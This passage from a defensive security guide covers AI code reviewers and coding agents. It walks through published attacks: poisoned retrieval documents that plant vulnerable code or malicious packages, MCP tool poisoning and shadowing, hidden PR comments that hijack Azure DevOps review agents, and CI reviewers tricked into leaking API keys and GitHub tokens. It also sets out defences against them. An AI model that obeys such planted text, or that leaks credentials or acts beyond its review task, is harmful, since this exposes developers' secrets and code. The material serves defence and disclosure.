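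These figures probably overstate the stronger reviewers' advantage over the default one. The default reviewer scores zero because the researchers selected attacks it had missed and reused its original results instead of running it again. A second run might have caught some of them by chance. In the earlier study, when Claude Code reviewed PRs it had already approved, it rejected about a quarter of them.

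None of the reviewers rejected the genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but those fixes were finished work by the projects' own developers, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms a stricter reviewer would raise on ordinary PRs.

The reviewer with a supplied exploit is meant as an ideal, since projects don't normally have exploits for flaws they don't know about. But every attack here reintroduced a flaw that a project had already fixed, so an owner can keep a test for each past vulnerability and run it in the CI pipeline on every PR. The pipeline should take these tests from the base branch so that a contributor can't delete or weaken them in the same PR. Passing them doesn't prove that a PR is safe, because even the reviewer with the exploit missed four attacks. In one, it approved a fix that covered only web addresses beginning with HTTP, although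 it had noticed the same problem with other kinds of address.

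## Poisoned documents in retrieval

Misleading text can be in the malicious PR itself, or retrieval can add text that an attacker published months earlier, somewhere nobody connects with the change. The document store that the harness searches might hold library documentation, code examples or reports of past vulnerabilities. An attacker poisons the store by getting a false document into it, or into a public source that the store's owner copies.

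### How retrieval picks documents

Retrieval software prepares the store in advance by splitting each document into passages, often several hundred tokens long, so that more than one fits in the context. An encoder model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

When a task arrives, the encoder also turns the search request into a vector, and the software compares it with the passages. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the vectors' lengths:

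$$\text{similarity}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{|q|\,|p|}$$

If the request has the vector (3, 4) and a passage has (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage with the vector (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The harness adds the few highest-scoring passages to the context. Some systems first reorder the leading candidates with a re-ranker, a second model that reads the request and each passage together. None of these steps tests whether a passage is true.

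*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack and set out two conditions a poisoned document must meet. It must rank high enough to enter the context, and it must then make the model give the attacker's answer.

Suppose the web shop's coding agent is writing a product search, and the harness adds the two best-matching passages from the shop's document store to its context. An attacker has planted a code example there that inserts the shopper's input directly into the query, with a comment above it describing this as safe.

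| Passage | Similarity | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted code example | 0.77 | – | 1 |
| How to index product names | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| How to write parameterised queries | 0.71 | 2 | 3 |
| How to sort results | 0.58 | 3 | 4 |

The planted example meets the first condition and pushes out the passage that would have contradicted it. It meets the second condition if the agent copies the flaw. The 0.77 comes from *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) and is the average score of poisoned examples built for a real retriever. The other scores are invented. Rewording the requests lowered the paper's average to 0.72, which would still be enough here.

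A poisoned document must match the question well enough to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a document that only repeats the question would score very well in retrieval but contain no false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to mislead the model. They planted five texts per question among 2.68 million clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions in one dataset. The attacker had no access to the retriever or the language model. A large store offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject.

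*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one poisoned text per question. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems don't store documents word for word, so older attacks can look weak in practice and give system owners false confidence. Its attack trains a model to write poisoned texts that still work after rewording and re-ranking.

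### Attacks on systems that write code

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, added real vulnerable functions to a store of about 12,000 secure ones. When the attacker knew the task in advance, a single vulnerable example left 48% of Code Llama's output vulnerable. When the attacker did not know the task, vulnerable code equal to 20% of the store left 36% vulnerable. Both figures include flaws the model would have written anyway, and there may be many of those. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of the C programs that models wrote without examples were vulnerable.

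Gadey and colleagues tested a more targeted attack. They took secure functions, put a chosen flaw into each and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. They planted one such example for each of 85 tasks, and all 85 reached the top three results. The generated code contained the chosen flaw in 79 cases with Code Llama 13B and in 68 each with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. The models reproduced SQL injection, the flaw in the shop's search box, in seven to nine cases out of ten.

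Retrieval was perfect partly because each request described the function that the researchers had planted. A real attacker has to guess what developers will ask for, though not their exact words. All 85 examples stayed in the top three after the rewording, and Code Llama still reproduced 78 of the flaws. The models were small and ran with reasoning turned off, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

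Planted documentation can also recommend a malicious package. Models rarely suggest obscure packages unprompted. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete a line importing a machine learning package, and it named scikit-learn every time. They then planted library documentation containing unusual characters that raised its search ranking and comments that recommended a package named similarly to a popular library. The attack succeeded more than half the time for the plotting libraries matplotlib and seaborn, and it could work when planted text made up only 0.01% of the store. An attacker can plant the documentation first and upload the package later, so a check that finds the package harmless or nonexistent may soon be out of date.

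*Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes HACKODE, an attack in which the attacker posts a working answer to a programming question and adds a comment of about 33 tokens that looks meaningless to people. The attacker has tuned those tokens on an open model until they made the model write code with a particular flaw, such as copying one number too many into a block of memory. On 35 Stack Overflow questions, the attack succeeded 84% of the time on average against four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters.

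The researchers also tested HACKODE on ChatChat, a real assistant application, using local web pages so that nobody else would find the planted answers. The attack succeeded in 82% of cases when the application ran on Mistral 7B and 70% on Code Llama 7B, an average of 76%. These rates appear to cover only the questions on which the attack had already worked against each model, since they match 23 successes out of 28 for Mistral and 23 out of 33 for Code Llama. Out of all 35 questions, the rate would be 66% for both.

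### Why reviewing may be different

HACKODE's 76% is not an estimate of how often a poisoned document would make a reviewer miss a flaw, because Zeng and colleagues left out questions that the models could answer unaided. The retrieved answer was therefore the model's main source. A reviewer also has the changed code in its context, and a planted document can't alter that code. An attack on a coding agent succeeds if the agent copies or garbles a line, but an attack on a reviewer has to make it misjudge a line it can read. Tokens tuned to produce one particular mistake in new code may have no effect on a reviewer's verdict.

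To mislead a coding agent through retrieval, an attacker has to guess what the developer will request. A code reviewer is easier to target in this respect if the harness builds its search query from the PR, because the attacker then writes the text that the retriever will try to match.

In the test closest to code review, Park, Choi and Nam (*Poisoned Playbooks*, 2026) planted false write-ups of vulnerabilities for AI agents that look for security flaws in hacking exercises. Each write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. When there was no correct write-up to compete with it, the false claim changed the agent's strategy in all 23 runs across Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini models. In four of the nine exercises, the agent dismissed a real flaw as a result.

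The agents rejected some of the false claims they retrieved. In one full run, the agent found the planted write-up but rejected it because the exercise's own code contradicted it. In another, the agent accepted a claim about an external component that it couldn't inspect. Park and colleagues conclude that whether an agent accepts a claim depends more on the evidence available against it than on the difficulty of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.6 also rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted, apparently because it knew more about the subject.

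A planted page that misdescribes the web shop's search function should therefore be fairly easy to refute if the reviewer opens the file that contains the function. A page claiming that the database library cleans every query automatically is more dangerous, because the library's code may not be in the repository.

Some reviewers are designed to rely on retrieved knowledge. Vul-RAG, a vulnerability detector described in *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026), builds its knowledge base from past vulnerabilities and their fixes. For each entry it retrieves, the model checks whether the new code has the same cause of vulnerability and whether it applies the same fix. An attacker who could edit an entry could describe an inadequate check as the fix, and the model might then pass any code containing that check.

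### Flaws in documentation services

Several services supply coding agents with current library documentation, usually through a context server. Upstash's Context7 is one of the most popular. It has around 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

Context7 let library maintainers add rules for AI assistants and passed them on unchecked. Researchers at Noma Labs found that an attacker could register a fake library, write malicious rules for it and wait for a developer's assistant to look it up, according to SC Media's *Context7 MCP Server flaw could allow malicious instructions for AI assistants*. A routine documentation request could then lead the agent to send out credentials and delete files, according to *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.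 The flaw affected versions up to 2.1.2. PointGuard AI's *Poisoned Documentation Could Hijack AI Coding Assistants* reports that Upstash, the company behind Context7, has since added filtering and that no exploitation had been confirmed when the researchers disclosed the flaw.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10, with no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. The flaw could delete everything in a developer's project folder, yet an owner who looks only at alerts marked high or critical would have missed it.

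Context Hub, an AI documentation service that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng launched in March 2026, accepts documents from the community. LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* reports a test in which a poisoned document introduced a fake dependency into developers' projects. The attack works only if someone first merges the document into Context Hub's repository. *New AI documentation service exposes coders to poisoning attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus caught some of the attacks, while cheaper models caught almost none.

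### What retrieved context is worth

An owner could avoid all of this by turning retrieval off, but coding agents would often be less useful without it. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4, without outside information, solved only 19 of 50 recently answered Stack Overflow questions. Newer models' training covers more, but it can't include library versions released afterward.

The benefit is less clear for finding vulnerabilities. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models on about 150 files from a production codebase whose flaws were not public. It compared a minimal prompt with a detailed security prompt, then added different kinds of context to the detailed one. One kind was the project's documentation and configuration files, which the harness chose by matching words. Another was a code graph from the static analysis tool CodeQL,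 showing which functions call each other and where outside data enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and project documents | Detailed prompt and code graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 31.5 | 42.0 |
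| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 25.5 |

All four models found fewer flaws with the project documents than with the detailed prompt alone, but that doesn't prove the documents did harm. GLM-5.1's runs cost about $71 each with the detailed prompt alone and $13 with the documents, so it probably did much less work with the documents. Composer's costs also fell sharply. The costs for GPT-5.5 and Gemma barely changed, but they found only 2.5 and 3.5 fewer flaws, and a model's count could shift by a third between runs.

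The code graph improved on the detailed prompt only for Gemma, the smallest model. In a second test, on 21 known flaws in C and C++ projects, the graph helped every model find one or two more. A false document also can't change the graph, because the harness computes it from the code.

The study suggests that removing general project documents from a reviewer's context loses little, but it did not test outside library documentation, which a reviewer may need to understand an unfamiliar function. A sensible default is to let coding agents retrieve documentation for the libraries they use, and to have reviewers rely on the code and look up documentation only when a finding depends on how a library behaves.

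### Protecting the store

The obvious first step is to restrict who can write to the store. Since a single document can be enough for an attack, limiting how much each contributor adds won't help, and someone has to approve every document. That is hard to do well. A reader would probably notice a strange package name but might miss a subtle flaw in an example, and HACKODE's code is correct apart from an odd comment. Removing comments from retrieved code would block that version of the attack, and hiding the tokens in a variable name instead reduced its success against Mistral from 80% to 11%. Removing comments would not help with the examples from Gadey and colleagues, where the code itself is vulnerable.

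Provenance means recording where each document came from, who approved it and when. With these records, the harness can use a library's official documentation over a forum post, and the owner can find and remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds this preference into retrieval by giving more weight to documents with a higher search rank or reliability score. Using rank this way assumes that it is hard for attackers to manipulate, which may be true of a web search engine. In a vector store, however, ImportSnare's planted documents outranked clean ones, so an owner should base the score on the source.

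Pinning means the harness uses a fixed copy of each document, matched to the project's library version, until someone approves a new one. An attacker then can't change the copy after approval. Pinning only the version of a context server isn't enough, because the service behind it can still change the text it sends. Pinned documentation also goes out of date, and a document poisoned before approval stays poisoned. The case for write restrictions, provenance and pinning is based on how the attacks work, not on measured reductions in their success.

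Answering from each document separately is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers. If five passages each form their own group, one poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the five answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even when the attacker knows the defence, as long as the number of malicious documents stays within a set limit.

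*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that the method needs extra model calls and assumes that good passages outnumber bad ones. That assumption is a problem for obscure libraries, where the planted page may be the only one on the subject. Combining answers is also harder for code than for facts, because five correct programs can look different. The method suits review agents better than coding agents, because the harness can keep any warning that appears in at least one of the separate reviews, though this produces more false alarms.

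Adding security guidance to the context reduces successful attacks, but many still succeed. Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder, which retrieves such guidance and places it beside the code examples. The number of successful attacks out of 85 fell from 68 to 34 for Qwen, from 68 to 51 for DeepSeek and from 79 to 60 for Code Llama. The guidance almost never kept the poisoned example out of the context, so the models usually received conflicting texts.

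Checking claims against the code avoids that choice when the code can settle the question. Park and colleagues found that telling agents to verify claims and retrieving from several sources both reduced the effect of poisoned write-ups when better evidence existed. Both worked less well for new vulnerabilities, which had little reliable coverage.

The rule for code comments should therefore also cover retrieved documents, so that the reviewer can't drop a finding solely because of what it reads in one. If the reviewer reads in a document that a library makes a query safe, it has to confirm this in the library's source code at the version the project uses, or with a test. The owner should also leave retrieved documents out of the second review, which already excludes comments and PR metadata, so that a poisoned document can't affect both reviews.

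## Hostile text from context servers and their tools

Some context servers, such as Context7, provide documentation. Others connect the model to issue trackers, databases or email, and many of these let it make changes as well as read data. Every server an owner connects adds its tool descriptions and the results of tool calls to the context, and either can contain an attack.

### How an MCP exchange works

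Anthropic introduced MCP, the protocol that most context servers use. The web shop's coding agent reaches the help desk through it as follows.

1. A developer adds the server to the harness's configuration. A local server runs on the developer's machine, while a remote one runs elsewhere and has a web address. The harness creates a client, the component that handles the connection to that server, and the client asks for a list of tools.
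2. The server returns a name, a description and an input format for each tool. The harness adds them to the context with the system prompt and the conversation so far.
3. The model picks a tool and writes a call with the inputs filled in. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server runs its code and returns a result. The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

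The entry for a tool that searches tickets might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_tickets",
  "description": "Search help-desk tickets by keyword and return the full text of each match.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "keyword": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

The model can't see the server's code, so it has to choose a tool from entries like this one. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop and found that these applications ran whatever tool call the model returned, without independently verifying the tool or its inputs. If the model picked a tool that no longer existed but still appeared earlier in the conversation, the application still tried to call it.

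Hostile text can enter this exchange in four ways.

| Route | Who writes the hostile text | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious server's tool description | The server's operator | As soon as the harness lists the tools |
| A description changed after approval | The operator, or someone who has taken over the server | When the harness next refreshes the list |
| A description that affects another server's tools | The operator of the malicious server | Whenever both servers are connected |
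| A result from an honest server | Anyone who can write to the data it returns | After the model calls the tool |

On the first three routes, the model reads the attacker's text before it has called any tool.

### Tool poisoning

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the AI security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. Invariant built a server with a tool that added two numbers. In the tool's description, Invariant instructed the model to first read two private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The files were the configuration file for the developer's context servers, which often contains credentials, and an SSH key, which can give access to other machines.

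When a user of the code editor Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server. The tool's description also told the agent to talk about mathematics so that the user wouldn't notice. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted one that sent email. The description of the malicious server's adding tool claimed that the email tool would fail unless every message went to a certain address. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant calls this "shadowing". The attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, so the log may show only calls to trusted tools, with a wrong address among the inputs.

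A server can also pass inspection and later start supplying hostile text, as in the "rug pull" described earlier. According to Li and Gao, harnesses fetch new descriptions when they restart, when the configuration changes or when a user turns a server off and on. A developer who restarts the editor may therefore load a description that nobody has approved. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* points out that the tool's name and the summary shown to users can stay the same while the text that guides the model changes. In June, Microsoft (2026) compared the effect of this to changing the agent's system prompt.

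An attacker can also take over or imitate someone else's server. Li and Gao found that some setup examples on one public registry (a site that lists servers) exposed the owners' access tokens, which an attacker could use to alter a legitimate server. Registries also linked to code repositories that had moved or disappeared, and an attacker could claim the old name. An attacker could also register a server with a name close to that of a popular one.

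Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, describe MCPoison, a flaw in Cursor's approval of server configurations. Once a user had approved a configuration, an attacker could use a poisoned version of it to run commands on the user's machine.

Invariant's demonstrations show that tool poisoning is possible, but they give no success rates and cover only one product in early 2025. The company also sells software that guards against such attacks. Current models may refuse instructions as crude as Invariant's. A subtler description, such as a false claim about which address the email tool accepts, contains fewer signs of an attack.

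### An honest server that passes on hostile text

In July 2026 Manifold Security, which works on AI agent security, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's official context server for Azure DevOps, a service for hosting code, tracking work and running CI pipelines. The attack text was in a PR description, which the server passed to the model. Nobody had tampered with the server or its tool descriptions.

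The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes Manifold's test in detail. The attacker, who could contribute to one project, opened a normal-looking PR there with instructions inside an HTML comment. As on GitHub, the web page hid the comment, but the server gave the agent the raw text.

When a developer then asked the agent to review the PR, it started a pipeline in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker couldn't open, and posted the page in a PR comment that the attacker could read. Azure DevOps allowed every step because the agent was using the developer's credentials. The attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to one agent.

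The same Microsoft server already used a partial defence called "spotlighting" in the tools that return wiki pages and build logs. Spotlighting wraps outside text in markers so that the model can recognise it as data. The tool that returns a PR lacked it, and The Hacker News found the gap still there when it checked the source code on 21 July. Spotlighting makes injection harder but doesn't prevent it, so the developer could still have been exposed even if the PR tool had used it. An owner can't infer much from a statement that a server uses a particular defence, because each tool returns its results separately and an attacker needs only one unprotected tool.

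The attack also required the developer to have wider access than the attacker, which Manifold considers normal because reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review. The agent also had to be able to run tools without asking, and Manifold had turned on automatic approval. If the agent had asked before each call, the developer might have wondered why a code review needed to start another project's pipeline, but nobody is there to ask when a review starts automatically.

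Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether it would change the code. It noted that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to use an AI tool on the PR. The need for write access narrows the threat, because the attacker would be a colleague, a contractor or someone with a stolen account, whereas any stranger can open a PR on a public GitHub project. That is less reassuring for a company that keeps projects separate so that not all of those people can see everything.

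Microsoft also advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. That wouldn't have helped a developer who reviewed them on the web page, because the page doesn't show the hidden comment.

Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that Microsoft acknowledged the issue after Manifold disclosed it. As of 21 July, Microsoft had not released a fixed version, and no one had publicly reported use of the attack outside Manifold's tests. In August, Microsoft made a hosted version of the server generally available, though Claude Code and Cursor couldn't connect to it at launch, according to InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026). Manifold tested only the version that runs on a developer's machine, but it told The Hacker News that the cause was in the server's code and not in how the agent connects. An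 owner can safely test either version by putting a harmless phrase in a hidden comment and checking the log to see what the tool returns.

Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar attack on GitHub's context server in May 2025. Text in a public issue led an agent to read a private repository and reveal its contents in a PR. Simon Willison cited the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. For the Azure DevOps agent, the wiki page was the private data, the PR description was the untrusted text and the comment tool was the way to send data out. None of these is unusual for a review agent, and Willison had warned that MCP makes them easy to combine.

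### How common the weaknesses are

Openly suspicious descriptions seem to be rare. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and scanned those from the four registries that only list servers hosted elsewhere. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions and 833 with exploitable flaws in their code. The 67,057 total includes servers from the two unscanned registries, so dividing 18 by it would understate how common suspicious descriptions were. A scan also can't detect descriptions that become hostile after it runs.

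Descriptions that misstate what a tool does are much more common. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them. They found a mismatch in 9.93%, or about 1,900 tools. Their definition covers both what a tool is for and what else it changes:

$$\text{mismatch} = (F_{\text{claimed}} \neq F_{\text{actual}})\ \text{or}\ (E_{\text{actual}} \not\subseteq E_{\text{disclosed}})$$

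Here F is the tool's function and E is the set of its side effects. Under the second condition, a tool fails if it has any side effect that its description leaves out. The table adapts the paper's examples, which all involve a tool for finding files.

| Type of mismatch | What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
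| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Different function | Searches local files | Deletes a local file |
| Ambiguous function | "Processes" local files | Searches them |
| Heavy use of resources | Searches local files | First indexes the whole disk |
| Undisclosed change | Searches local files | Also opens the folder to every user |
| Data leak | Searches local files | Also uploads the search terms |

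Most of the mismatches concerned function, and overclaiming was especially common. Overclaiming usually disappoints users rather than harming them, so the 9.93% figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous tools. The mismatched tools were also concentrated in a small fraction of the servers. The count depends on a language model's judgement. To make that judgement less sensitive to wording, Shi and colleagues asked the model separately whether the description matched the code and whether it didn't, and added a third step to settle disagreements.

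For an owner, the last two rows matter most. If a tool's description leaves out an upload, a developer who relies on that description will approve the tool without knowing that it sends data out. Many such mismatches are honest mistakes, such as a description that nobody updated when the code changed, but the agent will still leak the data.

Honest servers that return outside text are even more common. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and human evaluators confirmed that 95 of the tools (54%) were vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. A tool counted as vulnerable if an attacker's text could pass through it to the model in a form that met certain other conditions. The model did not have to obey the text, because whether it does depends on the model and the attacker's wording. The 54% therefore measures exposure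 to attack, and an attack on any one of these tools might still fail.

The study tested whether someone could find these tools from their descriptions alone. This is plausible for `search_tickets`, for example, because any program that matches its description must put ticket text into the context, and customers write the tickets. The researchers' system, MCPSEC, uses a language model to reason this way and writes a possible attack for an analyst to check. It found 94 of the 95 vulnerable tools at an average cost of $1.65 per server, while a simpler AI agent found 81.

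Those results show how few vulnerable tools MCPSEC missed, but not how many safe ones it flagged. The method deliberately keeps doubtful cases to miss fewer vulnerable tools. Flagging all 177 tools would have found all 95 vulnerable ones, along with 82 false alarms. The method also assumes that descriptions are accurate, but about one in ten tools in the study by Shi and colleagues had inaccurate ones. It's most useful where an owner can't inspect anything beyond the descriptions. Of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 16% offered only a remote address, with no public package or source code to inspect.

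The risk also depends on the application. Huang and colleagues rated the risk of seven applications from published reports of flaws and defences, then planted test attacks in tool descriptions.

| Application | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Low to medium |
| Claude Code | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | Medium |
| Langflow | Low to high |
| Cursor | Medium to high |
| Continue | Medium to high |
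| Cline | High |

Applications did better if they kept instructions separate from tool output, asked before running tools and limited how many calls the agent could chain. In the tests, Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to shadowing, hidden inputs and unauthorised tool calls. This fits the Ghostcommit tests, in which Cursor leaked a secret file and Claude Code refused to.

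But the ratings are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often attacks succeed. Past vulnerabilities count against a product, so one that attracts a lot of security research may look worse than one nobody has examined. The ratings also go out of date quickly. The paper appeared in March 2026, and some of its evidence concerns older models and versions that vendors have since patched. An owner could use the criteria to examine a product's current version and give less weight to its place in the table.

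### Checks before connecting a server

The inventory's first question, who can write the text, needs a separate answer for each of the server's tools, because one server may return both staff documents and messages from strangers. An error tracker is easy to misjudge, since an error report can include text that a visitor typed into a form. Reading the tool descriptions is an easy way to start, and a logged test call shows what the model receives, including any text not visible on the web page. Knowing who can write the text doesn't remove the risk, because the model may still follow instructions in a customer's ticket. Staff can also paste a customer's words into a document that the owner has listed as trustworthy.

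Pinning the descriptions protects against rug pulls. The harness computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, from each tool's full name, description and input format. If the hash no longer matches, the harness disables the tool until someone reads the new version. Invariant Labs recommends this and also pinning the server version. Someone still has to read the original description carefully, because one that was malicious from the start will pass every later check. The hash also doesn't cover the code of a remote server, which can start uploading search terms while its description stays the same. It doesn't cover results either, so pinning would not have helped in the Azure DevOps case.

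Whoever reviews the tool descriptions should read those from all connected servers together and question any that mention another server's tools. A shadowing attack can avoid naming its target, so it's safer to connect only the servers a task needs. A little-known server should not share a session with one that can send email or merge code.

The third check is whether the owner can give the agent the server's reading tools without its writing tools. A review agent needs to read the PR and the code around it, but it doesn't need to start pipelines. Microsoft's local server for Azure DevOps lets users load only some groups of tools, and Microsoft (2026) said in April that it was adding labels to the remote version to mark tools as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. These labels help an owner choose tools, but the server supplies the labels itself, and they don't stop a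 tool from acting differently from its label.

Even a genuinely read-only tool can leak data, because its inputs go to the server. In Invariant's first demonstration, the private key left the machine as an input to a calculator. A reviewer also has to publish its findings, so if it has read a secret, it can include the secret in an ordinary review comment, whether the comment is posted through a tool or by the harness.

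The last thing to check is how narrow a token the server will accept. Developers often connect a server with a personal token that has all their own permissions. A token for review should cover only the project under review, and should be read-only if the harness posts the comments. Such a token would have stopped Manifold's attack at the first step, because the agent could not have started a pipeline in the other project or opened its wiki. Unlike a warning to the model, a restricted token works even when the attacker has completely misled the agent.

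A narrow token still exposes everything within its scope, including any passwords developers have left in the code. Narrow tokens can also combine to give broad access. If one server can read the shop's private repository and another can post replies to customers, an agent connected to both can move data from the first to the second, even though neither token would allow that alone. Before adding a server, the owner should therefore check what the agent could read and where it could write with the new server and the existing ones combined.

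## Reviewers that hold credentials and can run commands

A reviewer in a CI pipeline can hold powerful credentials even if its owner never connects a context server, because the pipeline supplies them. On GitHub, the owner writes a workflow, a file that specifies which jobs GitHub Actions runs and which events, such as a new PR or issue, start them. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. A runner may receive a GitHub token, cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and keys for other companies' services (Microsoft, 2026). An AI reviewer needs at least a key for its model and some way to post comments.

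### How a misreading leaks a secret

Suppose the web shop runs its own AI reviewer whenever someone opens a PR, and lets it execute commands so that it can run the tests. The runner keeps the model key and the GitHub token in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. An attack could then take four steps.

1. A stranger opens a PR with an injected instruction in the title. The workflow starts, and the harness adds the title to the context.
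2. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and calls a tool that reads the environment variables. The secrets are now in the context.
3. The model includes them in its review, and the harness posts the review as a public comment.
4. The stranger copies the GitHub token and uses it until it expires. If the token has write access, the stranger can change the shop's code.

In many injection attacks, such as the Azure DevOps case, the attacker has to wait for someone to ask an AI system about the planted text. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) points out that the attacker doesn't have to wait when a workflow runs the agent, because opening a PR or an issue is enough to start it. The attacker can also plan ahead, because a public repository's workflow files show which events start the agent, which tools it has and where its output goes.

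By default, GitHub blocks the simplest version of this attack by withholding secrets from workflows that start when someone opens a PR from a fork, a separate copy of the repository. But an AI reviewer needs a key to call its model, so an owner who wants it to review strangers' PRs has a reason to override the default, and Guan says some do. The default also doesn't cover issues, where many of the attacks below begin.

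### From a leaked token to an altered repository

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) traces the whole attack path in Claude Code GitHub Actions, Anthropic's component for running Claude Code in a pipeline. By default, only people with write access to a repository could start it, but the check let every GitHub App through. Any developer can register a GitHub App, which is an automated account that can open issues on any public repository.

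An attacker could therefore use an app to open an issue that misled Claude into reading the environment variables and writing them into the issue. The attacker could use some of those variables to request a signed statement of the workflow's identity, then exchange it with Anthropic's server for a token that can change the repository's code and workflows. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component there and reached every project that used it.

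RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. RyotaK then reported a problem in an Anthropic example workflow for sorting new issues, which many projects had copied. Anyone could start the workflow, but its GitHub token could do little more than edit issues.

An attacker could get around that limit by getting Claude to reveal the token on the run's public summary page, then waiting for a trusted user to open an issue that mentioned Claude. The mention would start another workflow with stronger credentials. If the attacker used the token to edit the issue before Claude read it, the workflow would treat the attacker's text as the trusted user's. Anthropic has since turned off the public summary by default and made the component ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. An owner assessing a token should still check which other workflows treat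 text that the token can change as trusted.

### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026, Aonan Guan published attacks on three AI agents that run on GitHub Actions. He found the first himself and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacks' name, Comment and Control, is a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct machines they have taken over. These attacks used GitHub as the channel, with instructions arriving in titles, issues and comments, and stolen credentials going out in comments or commits.

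| Product | Where the attacker put the text | What the agent leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | PR title | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in a PR comment | Blocked one command, added security advice to the documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | A Gemini API key, in a public comment | Accepted the report, paid $1,337 |
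| Copilot's coding agent (GitHub) | Hidden HTML comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens, in a file in a PR | Called it a known limitation, said it was exploring further restrictions, paid $500 |

Anthropic's reviewer inserted the PR title directly into the prompt and started Claude without limiting its tools. Claude ran the attacker's commands and reported the results as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the Actions log, where few users would notice them. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

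Its fix blocked the command Guan had used to list running programs. Guan objects that other commands can read the same information, so he recommends allowing only the tools a job needs instead of trying to block every dangerous one.

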